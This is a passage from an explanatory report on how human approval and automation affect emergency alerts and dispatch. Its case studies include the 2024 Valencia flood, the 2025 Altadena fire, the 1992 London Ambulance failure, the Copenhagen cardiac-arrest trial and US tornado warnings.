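Critics of these promises argue that a president can make the final decision and still have little real control over it. If AI software selects the sensor data, estimates the chance of an attack and ranks the responses, a president with two or three minutes can do little except accept its assessment or reject it on instinct.

The officers of 1979 and 1980 had separate displays, so they could compare NORAD's processed warning with data straight from the sensors and see that the two did not match. Software that combined everything into one assessment would be easier to read, but officers could no longer make that comparison unless the designers kept the original data in view. A telephone call to NORAD would also help less if the staff there were looking at the same assessment and could not explain how the software had reached it.

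AI could also reduce false alarms, for instance by learning to recognise sunlight on clouds, but this could make the remaining errors harder to catch. Podvig lists the poor reputation of Soviet warning systems among the reasons officers dismissed false alarms. An officer whose system had been right for 20 years would have less reason to doubt it, and automation bias would further discourage doubt.

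The broader wording of 2022 is therefore more useful than a promise about the launch order alone. A government could put it into practice by requiring a display of sensor data that has not passed through the AI, and by authorizing a duty officer to report that the system itself seems to be wrong. It could also plan to absorb a first strike before retaliating, as the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War, to give leaders time to find out whether the warning was true.

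## Flood and fire alerts that came too late: Valencia and Los Angeles

If nobody approves a flood or fire alert, people stay where they are and may die. This differs from a nuclear launch, where the safe outcome is for the missiles to stay in their silos unless someone approves. In October 2024 officials in Valencia, in eastern Spain, discussed a phone alert for almost three hours while floodwater drowned people in the towns south of the city. In January 2025 people in western Altadena, near Los Angeles, got an evacuation order about nine hours after the fire started.

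### Valencia: from a red warning to a phone alert

The storm of 29 October 2024, known in Spain as the *dana* after its storm type, killed 229 people in Valencia, according to *229 víctimas esperan justicia* (García Jaén, Núñez and colleagues, 2025). Most died because the Poyo ravine, a usually dry channel, overflowed into crowded suburbs. The regional government could warn everyone in an area through ES-Alert, Spain's counterpart to WEA.

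The times below come mainly from a chronology by Spain's environment ministry, MITECO (2024), from Ara Balears' *This was the minute-by-minute report of the DANA day* (2025), and from the testimony of Jorge Suárez, the region's deputy director of emergencies, in a transcript published by the Congreso de los Diputados (2026).

| Time | Rain, water and calls | Officials |
|---|---|---|
| 7:36 a.m. | The weather agency issues a red warning, its highest level | The regional government keeps to its normal schedule |
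| 11:40 a.m. | Flow in the Poyo reaches 264 m³ a second, above all three warning levels | The river authority emails the region at 12:07; firefighters watch the ravine until about 2:30 |
| 3:50 p.m. | The flow has fallen to 29 m³ a second | |
| 4:26 to 5:02 p.m. | Rain gauges at Chiva and the Poyo pass their warning thresholds | The river authority emails each warning |
| 5 to 6 p.m. | 2,438 people call the emergency number | The emergency committee meets; Suárez proposes a mass message at about 5:15 and again at 5:38 |
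| 6 p.m. | The Poyo is overflowing | The committee suspends its video link with outside agencies for at least 45 minutes |
| 6:38 p.m. | | A message is ready to send |
| 6:40 p.m. | The flow reaches 1,686 m³ a second | The river authority emails this at 6:43, but nobody tells the committee |
| 8:11 p.m. | | The first alert asks people to avoid travel |
| 8:57 p.m. | | A second alert tells people to stay at home and go to higher floors |

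García Jaén and colleagues compared times of death with the officials' movements. About ten people had died when the committee first met, and 56 had died by the time the regional president, Carlos Mazón, finished lunch. Accounts of when he finished range from about 5:37 p.m. to 6:45 p.m. If the later time is right, about three-quarters of the victims were still alive when the message was ready at 6:38. According to Ara Balears, many people had drowned or were about to by the time the alerts went out.

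### Who could send the alert, and why they waited

The director of the region's flood plan decides how to protect the public. Emilio Argüeso, who ran the emergency agency, held that role until the emergency reached level 2 that afternoon, when it passed to his superior, Salomé Pradas, the regional minister for justice and the interior. The investigating judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has ruled that the regional government, not the town councils, was responsible for warning people (Ara, *The DANA judge refuses to investigate city councils and once again points*).

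Suárez told the parliamentary committee that his staff can dispatch fire crews automatically but can never send a mass alert that way. That night they had instructions to wait for the plan director's authorisation. Another technician told the judge that Pradas herself had given this instruction (Ara's *A technician, regarding the DANA alert*).

By Suárez's account, several arguments then delayed the message. His first draft told people to go to high ground, but José Miguel Basset, the head of the provincial fire service, feared that this would cause a stampede, and the advice was dropped. Senior officials wanted to tell the mayors first and set up a video call, which no mayor managed to join. Pradas doubted that she had the legal power to confine people to their homes. Ara's *A senior Emergency Services official claims that Salomé Pradas and the Fire* (2025) adds that politicians also asked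 for changes to the wording and spelling, including an accent in the name of the province.

But faster approval alone might not have warned the right people. The committee was worried about the Forata dam, on a different river, and had planned the alert for the towns below it. The committee learned about the Poyo only after 7 p.m., from photographs and mayors' phone calls, and then had to widen the alert area. If Pradas had approved the message at 6:38, it might have missed the suburbs where most people died.

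Earlier in the day the danger had seemed to ease. The flow in the Poyo fell from around noon until at least 3:50 p.m., and the sun was shining in the suburbs at midday. At 1 p.m. Mazón announced that the storm would weaken by 6 p.m., according to ABC News' *Flood survivors say regional Spanish officials waited too long to warn them*. He may have said this because the red warning was due to end at 6 p.m., but the weather agency later extended the warning.

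Some mayors warned residents on their own before the regional alert went out. At about 6:40 p.m., the mayor of Carlet told people to shelter on upper floors (Marco, 2026, *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado a*). At 7:05 p.m., Catarroja's town hall told residents on Instagram not to go out or take their cars (Marco, 2026, *La alcaldesa de Catarroja acredita ante la jueza que alertó del peligro*). Carlet's message gave better advice than the regional alert, but a social media post reaches far fewer people than an alarm on every phone.

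### What the inquiry has found, and what the accused say

By early December 2026 the judge was still investigating Pradas and Argüeso for reckless homicide and injury, and nobody had stood trial. In February 2025 she called the alert "notably late" and wrong in its content, because many victims died at home, in garages or in the street (La Marea's *La jueza de la dana* (2025)). She considered the deaths avoidable, but not the damage to property.

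In October 2026 the judge went further and found "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district on the southern edge of Valencia city (RTVE's *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que Pradas y* (2026)). She thought an alert telling people to go upstairs could have saved lives there (Barrionuevo's *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (2026)). Later that month she wrote that the region should have had everyone available watching the ravines constantly, even from the day before. The investigation is expected to last until at least April 2027 (Crònica Camp de Túria's *La investigació judicial de la dana continua apuntant a la gestió del* (2026)).

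Mazón, who has since left the presidency, is not formally a suspect. The region's high court declined to investigate him in March 2026. In September prosecutors were considering whether he had given false testimony to the parliamentary committee (El Plural's *La Fiscalía estudia si Mazón cometió un delito de falso testimonio por* (2026)).

Both accused blame the specialists. Ara's *Mazón's advisor declares through tears that she had no knowledge of emergencies* reports that Pradas told the judge she had been in the post for only three months, had no technical knowledge of emergencies, and was never warned that the Poyo might overflow. She argued that she shared command with the Spanish government's delegate. Her lawyers deny that her legal question delayed the alert, saying the discussion ran in parallel with the preparations. She says she first saw a draft shortly before 7 p.m.

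Argüeso blamed Suárez, Basset and the head of the river authority. He said he learned only two weeks later that the firefighters had stopped watching the ravine. Pradas's video producer supported part of this account, telling the judge that Suárez and Basset had argued over what the message should say.

The ministry's chronology partly supports the defence. It lists no email about the flow in the Poyo between 4:13 and 6:43 p.m., while the flow rose almost sixtyfold. Five people from the river authority were at the meeting, and Suárez says none of them mentioned the ravine until late. But the rainfall emails kept arriving, and the emergency number received more than 15,000 calls before the alert went out (Ara's *112 received more than 15,000 calls for the DANA before the alert*). The region had evidence of a disaster, even if it did not know clearly which river was causing it. The control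 room had less than half its planned staff that day, which made it harder to put that evidence together.

Whether an earlier alert would have saved lives depends partly on its instructions. On 2 December 2026 the mayor of Benetússer, one of the flooded towns, testified that it would have (RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes* (2026)). Suárez said he could not know. An alert at 6:38 telling people in the suburbs to go upstairs would very probably have saved many of them. The text ready at that time told them only to stay at home, which could have trapped some people on the ground floor but might have kept others out of their cars.

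### Altadena: an order at 3:25 a.m.

The Eaton Fire started in the hills above Altadena at about 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025, during a violent windstorm. The county ordered parts of eastern Altadena to evacuate at about 7:26 p.m. People west of Lake Avenue, which divides the town, got no order until about 3:25 a.m., hours after the first reports of fire there. Eighteen of the 19 people who died in the fire were in west Altadena.

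In September 2025, the consultancy McChrystal Group published an after-action review commissioned by Los Angeles County. The reviewers found no single cause. County policies were outdated and unclear about how the fire department, the sheriff's department and the Office of Emergency Management shared responsibility for evacuations. In practice, fire and sheriff's commanders in the field decided which areas to evacuate, and staff at the emergency office then prepared and sent the alert. Passing a decision along this chain typically took 20 to 30 minutes.

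That is a long time in a fast fire, but it accounts for only a small part of the delay. According to the review, a member of the fire department's staff suggested evacuating the foothill communities farther west around midnight. Commanders interviewed later did not remember the suggestion, and more than three hours passed before the order. Most of the delay therefore came before the alert reached the people who would send it, so a quicker approval form would not have helped much.

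The commanders also had trouble tracking the fire because the wind had grounded aircraft and was carrying embers far ahead of the flames, and mobile phone connections were unreliable. As in Valencia, the people with authority were dealing with one part of the disaster while people were dying in another.

### The wrong ten million phones

Two days later the county made the opposite mistake. At about 4 p.m. on 9 January it tried to send an evacuation warning to people near the Kenneth Fire, on the western edge of the San Fernando Valley. The message went to phones across Los Angeles County, which has about 10 million residents. It referred only to "your area", so people nowhere near a fire had reason to think they should prepare to leave. The county sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

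An investigation by Congressman Robert Garcia's office, published in May 2025, found that county staff had drawn the correct area on the map and saved it. The Genasys alert software probably failed to pass that area to the federal gateway, perhaps because of a network fault, and the alert defaulted to the whole county. The software did not warn staff that the area was missing. Some phones repeated old alerts over the following days, which the investigation linked to problems in the mobile networks.

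Human approval did not prevent this error, because it arose after the staff had approved the message. A second officer looking at the same map would have approved it too. An automatic check would work better. The software could block a local evacuation message with no area attached, or require confirmation before sending one to a hundred times more people than the map showed. Neither check would noticeably delay a correct alert.

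### Sending the alert unless someone objects

One proposal for slower disasters is to have software send an alert when a river gauge or a fire passes a set point, unless an official vetoes it within a few minutes. The alert would then go out even if officials were absent, overwhelmed or unable to agree.

The earlier formula shows when the change is worthwhile. Let *u* be the chance that nobody decides before the waiting period ends. With real-time approval, no decision means no alert, which scores zero. With a veto, no decision means an automatic alert, worth *pL* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. If someone does decide, the two arrangements give the same result. Moving from approval to veto therefore changes the score by

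*u* × [*pL* − (1 − *p*)*C*].

A veto is better whenever *p* is above the basic alert threshold, and *u* affects only the size of the difference. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a flood, a timely alert is worth 100 and a false one is worth −10. An unreviewed alert is then worth 30 − 7 = 23 on average. If officials fail to decide one time in five, a veto adds 0.2 × 23 = 4.6 to the average score.

The formula treats a failure to decide as unrelated to the danger. In Valencia the two were probably related, because the calls and rescues that overwhelmed the staff were signs of a severe flood. This link makes the case for a veto somewhat stronger.

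Automatic flood warnings already exist on a small scale. Besides the sirens in the Swiss Illgraben, the town of Comfort, Texas, has a siren that sounds when a gauge on Cypress Creek shows the water has reached a set level. Firefighters can also sound it by hand. Neither system waits to see whether an official objects. It is unclear whether any country automatically sends phone alerts for floods or fires unless an official objects.

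In Valencia, the river authority's monitoring system automatically generated a warning when rain passed a threshold, but the warning then went by email to an overloaded control room. MITECO's chronology lets us estimate when different rules would have alerted the public directly.

| Rule | First met | Time before the actual alert | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow in the Poyo above the highest warning level | 11:40 a.m., then again by 6:40 p.m. | 8 hours 31 minutes, then at least 1 hour 31 minutes | The first rise faded within hours |
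| More than 30 mm of rain in an hour at Chiva | 4:26 p.m. | 3 hours 45 minutes | Probably many false alerts in ordinary autumn storms |
| Both one-hour and four-hour rain thresholds passed at both gauges | 5:02 p.m. | 3 hours 9 minutes | Chosen with hindsight |

Allowing 15 minutes for a veto would shorten each of these times by that much and still leave a useful warning. Because it is easy to find a rule that fits one flood, the authorities would need to test the third rule, which looks best, on many years of past storms before using it. That would show how often it would have sent people upstairs unnecessarily.

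The noon reading is a harder problem because an alert at 11:40 would have told people in sunny suburbs to go upstairs about six hours before the ravine overflowed. An official who saw the flow falling would reasonably have cancelled the alert, and some residents might have ignored the next one. A milder first message, telling people to keep away from ravines, would have suited the evidence better. The instruction to go upstairs could then have gone out automatically when heavy rain resumed upstream.

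A veto would also have let Basset and others stop the alert, and officials who feared a stampede might have done so. The rule would need to name one person who can object, require a reason, and end each veto after, say, 20 minutes unless that person renews it. The committee could then have kept arguing without delaying the alert.

### When gauges fail and roads are blocked

Gauges can fail just when people need them. According to a Particle News summary, Pradas's lawyers cite the head of the river authority as acknowledging widespread sensor failures. The flood also destroyed the gauge on the Poyo that evening. But officials can still send alerts themselves under an automatic rule, so a failed gauge leaves the public no worse off than they would be without the rule, provided staff keep watching. Designers can also combine water levels with upstream rainfall. If a gauge stops reporting during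 heavy rain, the river may have carried it away, so the system should treat the lost signal as a danger sign and call someone.

False readings are a bigger problem, because a faulty sensor could trigger a needless evacuation of a town. Requiring a matching reading from a second gauge would prevent most such errors, as long as the two gauges don't share a power supply or data link. When a flood is still an hour or more away, there is time to check the second gauge and call someone near the river.

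The risk of sending people down the wrong evacuation route is a stronger objection, especially in fires. A program that knows only where the flames are could send thousands of people down a road that is already burning or jammed. In a flash flood, the best advice is often to go upstairs, which requires no road. That advice also answers much of Basset's worry, at least in towns that aren't below a dam that might break and release a wave several metres high.

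For fires, officials can divide a town into zones and choose routes and trigger points in advance. The automatic message could go first to the zones nearest the fire, while officials check the roads and update the route. This would still have been difficult in Altadena, where embers started new fires and there was no clear front to track. A simpler rule that might have worked better there is to send an evacuation order 15 minutes after fire staff recommend one, unless the commander objects. If someone had entered the midnight recommendation into such a system, west Altadena would have received its order at about 12:15 a.m., roughly three hours earlier than it did.

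Needless evacuations can also cause car crashes and kill frail patients who are moved out of hospitals or nursing homes. The alert threshold should therefore depend on the action required, as it does for lifts and factories in an earthquake. Going upstairs is easy for most people, so an automatic alert telling them to do so makes sense even when a flood is fairly unlikely. Evacuating a hospital should require stronger evidence and a decision by its staff, who can start preparing when the lower threshold is passed.

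Automatic alerts also face a legal obstacle. Suárez's testimony suggests that Spanish emergency staff would not send a mass alert on their own authority, and software could hardly have more authority than they do. The plan's director would have to approve the rule beforehand, including its wording and the area it covers. Months before the next flood, lawyers could settle whether an alert may order people to stay indoors, and mayors could comment on the text.

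## Automatic calls for help and automated dispatch

A false flood alert takes up some of people's time and attention. A false call for an ambulance or a police car takes up a crew, and the harm depends on who else needs that crew. Suppose a town has ten ambulances and each call occupies one for an hour. If there are five real calls an hour, a false one wastes fuel, but if there are ten, it keeps a patient waiting. False calls therefore do more harm when the service is busy, and an alert threshold that works on a quiet night may be too low on a busy one.

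Emergency services can automate raising the call, judging how urgent it is, and sending a crew. If a machine only raises the call, an operator can still catch a mistake before anyone sets off. If software also chooses and sends the crew, an error may go unnoticed until the wrong ambulance arrives or no ambulance comes.

### Burglar alarms that need a witness

Nearly all automatic burglar alarm calls in the United States are false. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing estimates that 2% to 6% are valid and that false alarms make up 10% to 25% of all calls to police. In Dallas in 2004, 2.8% of 62,000 alarm calls were valid.

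If 3% of alarms are real, the basic threshold rule favours sending a car only when a timely response is worth at least 32 times the cost of a wasted trip. Some police departments have decided that a response isn't worth that much, and now require someone to verify the alarm first. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* describes a rule, in force since December 2000, that an eyewitness, usually a private guard, must confirm the alarm before officers go. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that such rules typically cut alarm calls by around 90%, and that Salt Lake City gained the equivalent of five full-time officers.

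According to the Seattle Police Department's *Monitored Alarms*, officers do not respond to a door sensor or motion detector alone, but will go if there is also video, sound or a witness. They still respond to every panic, robbery and duress alarm. This exception makes sense because a person in danger has usually pressed the button, and a delay could be fatal.

The alarm industry dislikes the policy. Margulies (2025), in *SIAC Alert*, complained that Seattle's police gave less than a month's notice and held no public hearings. A more serious objection is that a burglar may leave before the guard arrives. The savings in police time do not show whether burglaries increased.

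The same rule would be riskier for fire alarms. A fire grows while someone checks, and people may be asleep in the building, so a fire service can reasonably send a crew on much weaker evidence. It can call the building while the crew is travelling and turn the crew back if there is no fire.

### Cars that call for themselves

Europe's eCall system detects a serious crash, calls the emergency number and sends the car's location. People in the car can also press an SOS button.

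People pressing the eCall button caused over 90% of Britain's false eCalls in 2024, based on figures in the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025). They made more than 85% of all calls, and about three-quarters of those were false, compared with about a third of the calls triggered by crash sensors. Having a person start the call therefore made the system less accurate.

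An operator can often identify a false eCall by talking to the people in the car, which takes the operator's time but avoids sending a crew. The system's benefits also seem modest so far. *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland* (Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues, 2026) covers 2019 to 2023. Traficom, the Finnish agency that commissioned the study, says that eCall prevented an estimated one road death in that time and that about 80% of the calls were false. Only about one in eight Finnish cars and vans has the system, so the number of lives saved should grow as more vehicles get it.

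Missed calls are harder to notice than false ones. The European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) reports that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall as phone companies close their older networks. According to the study, replacement equipment for existing cars will probably not be available before 2030.

### Phones that mistake a skier for a car crash

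In 2022 Apple added crash detection to its new phones and watches. According to KSL's *Dispatchers get accidental 911 calls from skiers because of iPhone crash technology*, a hard jolt makes the device sound an alarm and show a message that the user can dismiss. If the user does nothing for 20 seconds, the device calls 911 and plays a recorded message.

Apple's crash detection soon began making false emergency calls from ski areas. The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams* reported that the dispatch centre in Summit County, Colorado, received 111 automatic crash calls in November, 338 in December and 524 in January. Many were false, but the centre's two call-takers rang back every time, and if nobody answered, the ski patrol went to the coordinates. The Colorado Sun reported 15 to 20 such calls a day in nearby Pitkin County. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection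 software triggers fake 911 calls* reported that the sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls in one season from 1 December.

The countdown lets the person who knows best whether help is needed cancel the call. It delays the call by only 20 seconds, which is little compared with the time an ambulance takes to arrive. But it works only if a lack of response means that something is wrong. A driver who doesn't respond to a loud alarm after a car crash may well be unconscious, while a skier may just not have noticed it because the phone is under a thick jacket.

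The hypothetical figures below show how much this matters. They assume 1,000 hard jolts in each setting and the same countdown.

| | In cars | On ski slopes |
|---|---|---|
| People seriously hurt | 200 | 10 |
| Of these, unable to cancel | 180 | 9 |
| Unhurt people who miss the alarm | 80 of 800 | 495 of 990 |
| Share of calls that are real | 69% | 2% |

A longer countdown would help little if skiers cannot hear it. The phone could instead use the 20 seconds to gather more evidence. If it keeps moving down the slope after the jolt, the skier is probably fine. Users can switch the feature off, but then it will not call for help if they crash on the drive home.

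### The Copenhagen trial

When someone's heart stops, the emergency dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest quickly and tell the caller to start chest compressions. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a program to help with this. It listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a preset threshold, the program could show an alert on the dispatcher's screen.

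From September 2018 to December 2019, the researchers randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert for each of 5,242 calls that the software had flagged. Dispatchers who saw an alert were instructed either to ignore it or to accept it and send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle at once. The researchers then excluded false alerts and some other calls, such as those where someone had already begun resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed cardiac arrests.

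| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the cardiac arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. However, across all 169,049 calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. In the trial, the software also raised the alert about 20 seconds before the dispatchers typically recognised the arrest.

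The software's weakness was false alerts. Only 17.8% of its alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. A dispatcher who had seen four or five false alerts for every true one had some reason to trust the caller's answers more than the software's alerts.

Dispatchers in the trial also had little room to improve. The trial included only arrests that the software had flagged, and these were apparently easier than average, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help. Blomberg and colleagues chose the number of calls to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5. A gain of a few points remains possible.

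They also calculated that dispatchers would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests if they had acted on every alert, but would have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulance trips for each additional arrest recognised. The trade-off looks worthwhile only when ambulances are available.

The trial did not test automatic dispatch. With automatic dispatch, software could send an ambulance as soon as it raised an alert, while the dispatcher kept questioning the caller and recalled the crew if the alert proved false. This system would need to be more reliable than the one in Copenhagen, where the software missed a quarter of all calls because servers were overloaded.

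### Choosing who gets the next ambulance

Software may be more useful when the dispatcher has to make a choice anyway. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of situations in which two or more lower-priority patients were waiting and one ambulance became free. In half of these cases, the screen marked the patient the software rated most at risk. The dispatcher then discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls.

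The first ambulance went to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the software and 62.5% without it, judged by the vital signs that crews later measured. A wrong suggestion from the software can make the sicker patient wait longer, but it does not send out an extra crew.

The evidence is fairly weak. The trial's result only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers stopped at 1,245 of a planned 1,500 cases, partly because one of them needed the study for a doctoral thesis. In *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) rated the trial at high risk of bias. Of the 18 studies they reviewed, all published since 2021, only the Copenhagen and Swedish trials were randomised. Eleven studies developed new models, but none of those tested its model on independent data from elsewhere.

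### AI in emergency call centres

Cities are already using software to triage emergency calls, without waiting for better trials. In Seattle, software from the Danish company Corti listens to all 911 medical calls and prompts dispatchers to transfer less serious ones to a nurse line. Beekman (2026) reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that live prompts began in December 2023 and that transfers rose by 32%. The fire department's medical director had hoped dispatchers would also become more consistent with one another, but they did not.

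A mistaken prompt in Seattle could deprive a patient of an ambulance, whereas in Copenhagen it would have sent an unnecessary one. Callers on the nurse line may wait hours. In 2022, before the live prompts began, a woman waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, never received care, and later died. Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty, which gives some protection. But the department has no figures on whether patients do better or worse, so nobody can say whether the extra transfers were right.

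New Orleans uses AI much more narrowly. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes software that answers a 911 call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. The software asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash, and any answer other than "yes" returns the caller to the queue for a person. Callers who say yes can hang up, or stay on the line if they were in the crash or know something new.

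The city had used the tool for two years before the tool attracted attention in July 2026. Poltorak (2026), in *911 gets an AI assist*, notes that the emergency district objected to a headline suggesting that AI now answered 911 calls in general. The rule sends most doubtful cases to a person. The rule could still fail if a caller mistook a second, nearby crash for the first. The district calls the tool a success but has given no count of such mistakes.

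Seoul's system handles a wider range of calls during surges, when callers would otherwise hear a recorded message asking them to wait. The Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting* reported in July 2025 that the software could talk to 240 callers at once and pass urgent cases to staff first. In four months it took 11,434 calls and classed 2,250 as urgent. The number of urgent calls among the other 9,184 is important but missing. The city planned to have staff monitor the AI's answers in real time as it extended the system to ordinary days.

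Other centres have kept AI away from urgent decisions. Fairfax County, Virginia (2025) tested it on the non-emergency line, where more than 30% of calls were simple questions. The City of Long Beach, California uses it to score how dispatchers handled calls after the calls end, so the scoring cannot delay an ambulance.

Newer models have produced some promising results outside live call centres. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could judge the urgency of patients' needs from short written notes of calls. On one set of cases, models working alone rated up to 50% of the cases as more urgent than they were. When the software made the models work through the guidelines that telephone nurses use, that figure fell to 2% or less, and the models still missed few urgent cases. This is a form of advance approval, because clinicians had settled the questions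 before any patient called.

A system can also perform worse in practice than its test results suggest. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on past calls in Bergen, Norway. It detected 81.0% of strokes and correctly ruled out 79.6% of other cases. But strokes made up 23% of the calls in the test, and Bergen's figures suggest the true share is about 1%. At that rate, roughly 96% of the model's alerts would be false unless the designers raised the threshold for an alert.

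### London, October 1992

The London Ambulance Service once let a computer choose which ambulance to send, with very little human correction. The service covered 6.8 million people and took up to 1,600 emergency calls a day. Previously, staff wrote each call on a paper form, a conveyor belt carried the form across the room, and an allocator picked an ambulance. Managers wanted software to choose the ambulance in most cases.

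For some months London's ambulance service used the new software with paper copies as a backup. Each of its three divisions had an allocator who worked beside a radio operator and could overrule the computer. At 7 a.m. on 26 October 1992, managers removed the paper copies, rearranged the control room, merged the three divisions and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed.

The system coped while there were few calls. As the morning got busier, errors began to feed on one another. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) traces how:

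1. The computer lost track of some ambulances. Radio blind spots blocked their signals, crews under pressure missed the buttons that reported their status, and some crews took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to.
2. Using these wrong positions, the computer sent several ambulances to one patient, or sent a distant one when a closer one was free.
3. That left fewer ambulances for everyone else. The software had to search farther away for each new patient, and the calculation took longer.
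4. When an ambulance's status was wrong, the computer put patients who already had a crew back on the waiting list. It also produced error messages faster than staff could deal with them. Unanswered messages generated more messages, and the queue slowed the whole system.
5. Messages scrolled off the top of the screen, where staff overlooked them. At one stage someone cleared the error queue to speed things up, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.
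6. People who were still waiting rang again. The average time to answer a call peaked at about 10 minutes.
7. Crews became frustrated by the delays and by the public's reaction. This may have led more of them to press the wrong buttons or swap vehicles, which gave the computer still more wrong positions.

The Independent reported that some ambulances took several hours to arrive. Yet demand was ordinary, and the service carried fewer patients on each of the two days than its October average. The inquiry concluded that the computer had not failed technically. It worked as designed, but the design needed almost perfect information.

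Asking an allocator to approve each dispatch would not have helped much if the allocator saw only the same wrong positions that the computer used. Before 26 October, staff could correct the computer by talking to crews over the radio. That day they had instructions to keep radio conversations to a minimum, so they lost their best independent source of information.

On the afternoon of 27 October the service went back to paper copies and human allocators. The computer failed completely shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November. A programmer had left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance set off, and the memory ran out after three weeks. The backup did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers that staff were using again. This total failure did less damage than the partial one in October because it happened at a quiet hour, staff could see at once that the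 system had stopped, and they knew how to work on paper.

It is unclear how many people died because of the delays. *Safety failure*, a text on a University of Cambridge website, repeats a common estimate of about 20. The inquiry pointed out that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death. Both could be true, since a delay can reduce a patient's chances of survival even if no one can prove that it caused the death.

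The inquiry still wanted London to have computer dispatch, but introduced in stages. Computers would first help with taking calls, then give human allocators reliable vehicle positions, and only later suggest which ambulance to send. Once staff had complete confidence in the system, call-takers could act on a suggestion directly, but only if the ambulance was reasonably close, for example within 10 minutes.

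### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act classifies software for emergency calls as high-risk. According to a summary by RAYVN, a software company, the relevant entry covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches or prioritises police, firefighters or medical crews, or sorts emergency patients by urgency. The classification depends on what the system does, whatever its maker calls it.

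Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override or ignore its output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every decision in real time. The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

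A call centre that takes Article 14 seriously would keep a separate source of information, such as radio contact with crews, and regularly practise working without the software. The London system might fall outside the Act, which does not cover programs that only follow rules written entirely by people.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a trade association, reports that an EU law adopted in June 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. Many call centres may have even longer because public authorities run them. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a note on the proposal by the law firm Kennedys, says that high-risk systems used by public authorities would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

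## What false alarms do to trust: tornado warnings in the United States

A false emergency call ties up an ambulance crew for an hour or so, but a false public warning may do longer-lasting damage if it makes people slower to respond to the next one. US tornado warnings offer the longest record of this possible cry-wolf effect, because most of them are false and researchers have studied the public's response for decades. Forecasters decide whether to issue each warning, but the people who receive it have to decide whether to believe it, just as they would with an automatic phone alert.

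### About seven warnings in ten

The false-alarm ratio is the number of false warnings divided by the number of warnings issued. The National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

The National Weather Service aims for a false alarm ratio of at most 71%. It met that goal in 9 of 12 years from fiscal 2011, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025). *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) put the ratio at 74% over the previous five years, so the current figure is probably around 70%. The service issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025 (Graham, 2026). At 70%, about 2,100 of them would have been false.

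Forecasters can lower the false alarm ratio by requiring stronger evidence before they warn, but they then miss more tornadoes. Suppose they watch 100 rotating storms. Twenty have a 60% chance of producing a tornado, 30 have a 30% chance and 50 have an 8% chance, so about 25 tornadoes will form.

| Warn when the chance is at least | Warnings | False warnings | False-alarm ratio | Tornadoes missed |
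|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 75 | 75% | 0 of 25 |
| 20% | 50 | 29 | 58% | 4 of 25 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 13 of 25 |

Official preferences have shifted. In 2005 NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, reported that emergency managers and the media found a higher false alarm ratio "tolerable" if it brought longer warning times and better accuracy. By 2017 forecasters were using a higher threshold for issuing warnings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters' skill had not changed, so they raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time. Bewley and colleagues found that the service consistently fell short of its other two goals, which are now to warn for at least 72% of the average tornado's track and to give 13 minutes' notice.

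This trade makes sense only if people respond better when fewer warnings are false.

### Evidence that false alarms do harm

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas of the country with different false-alarm ratios. After allowing for other influences, such as the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning, they found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the local ratio was one standard deviation higher.

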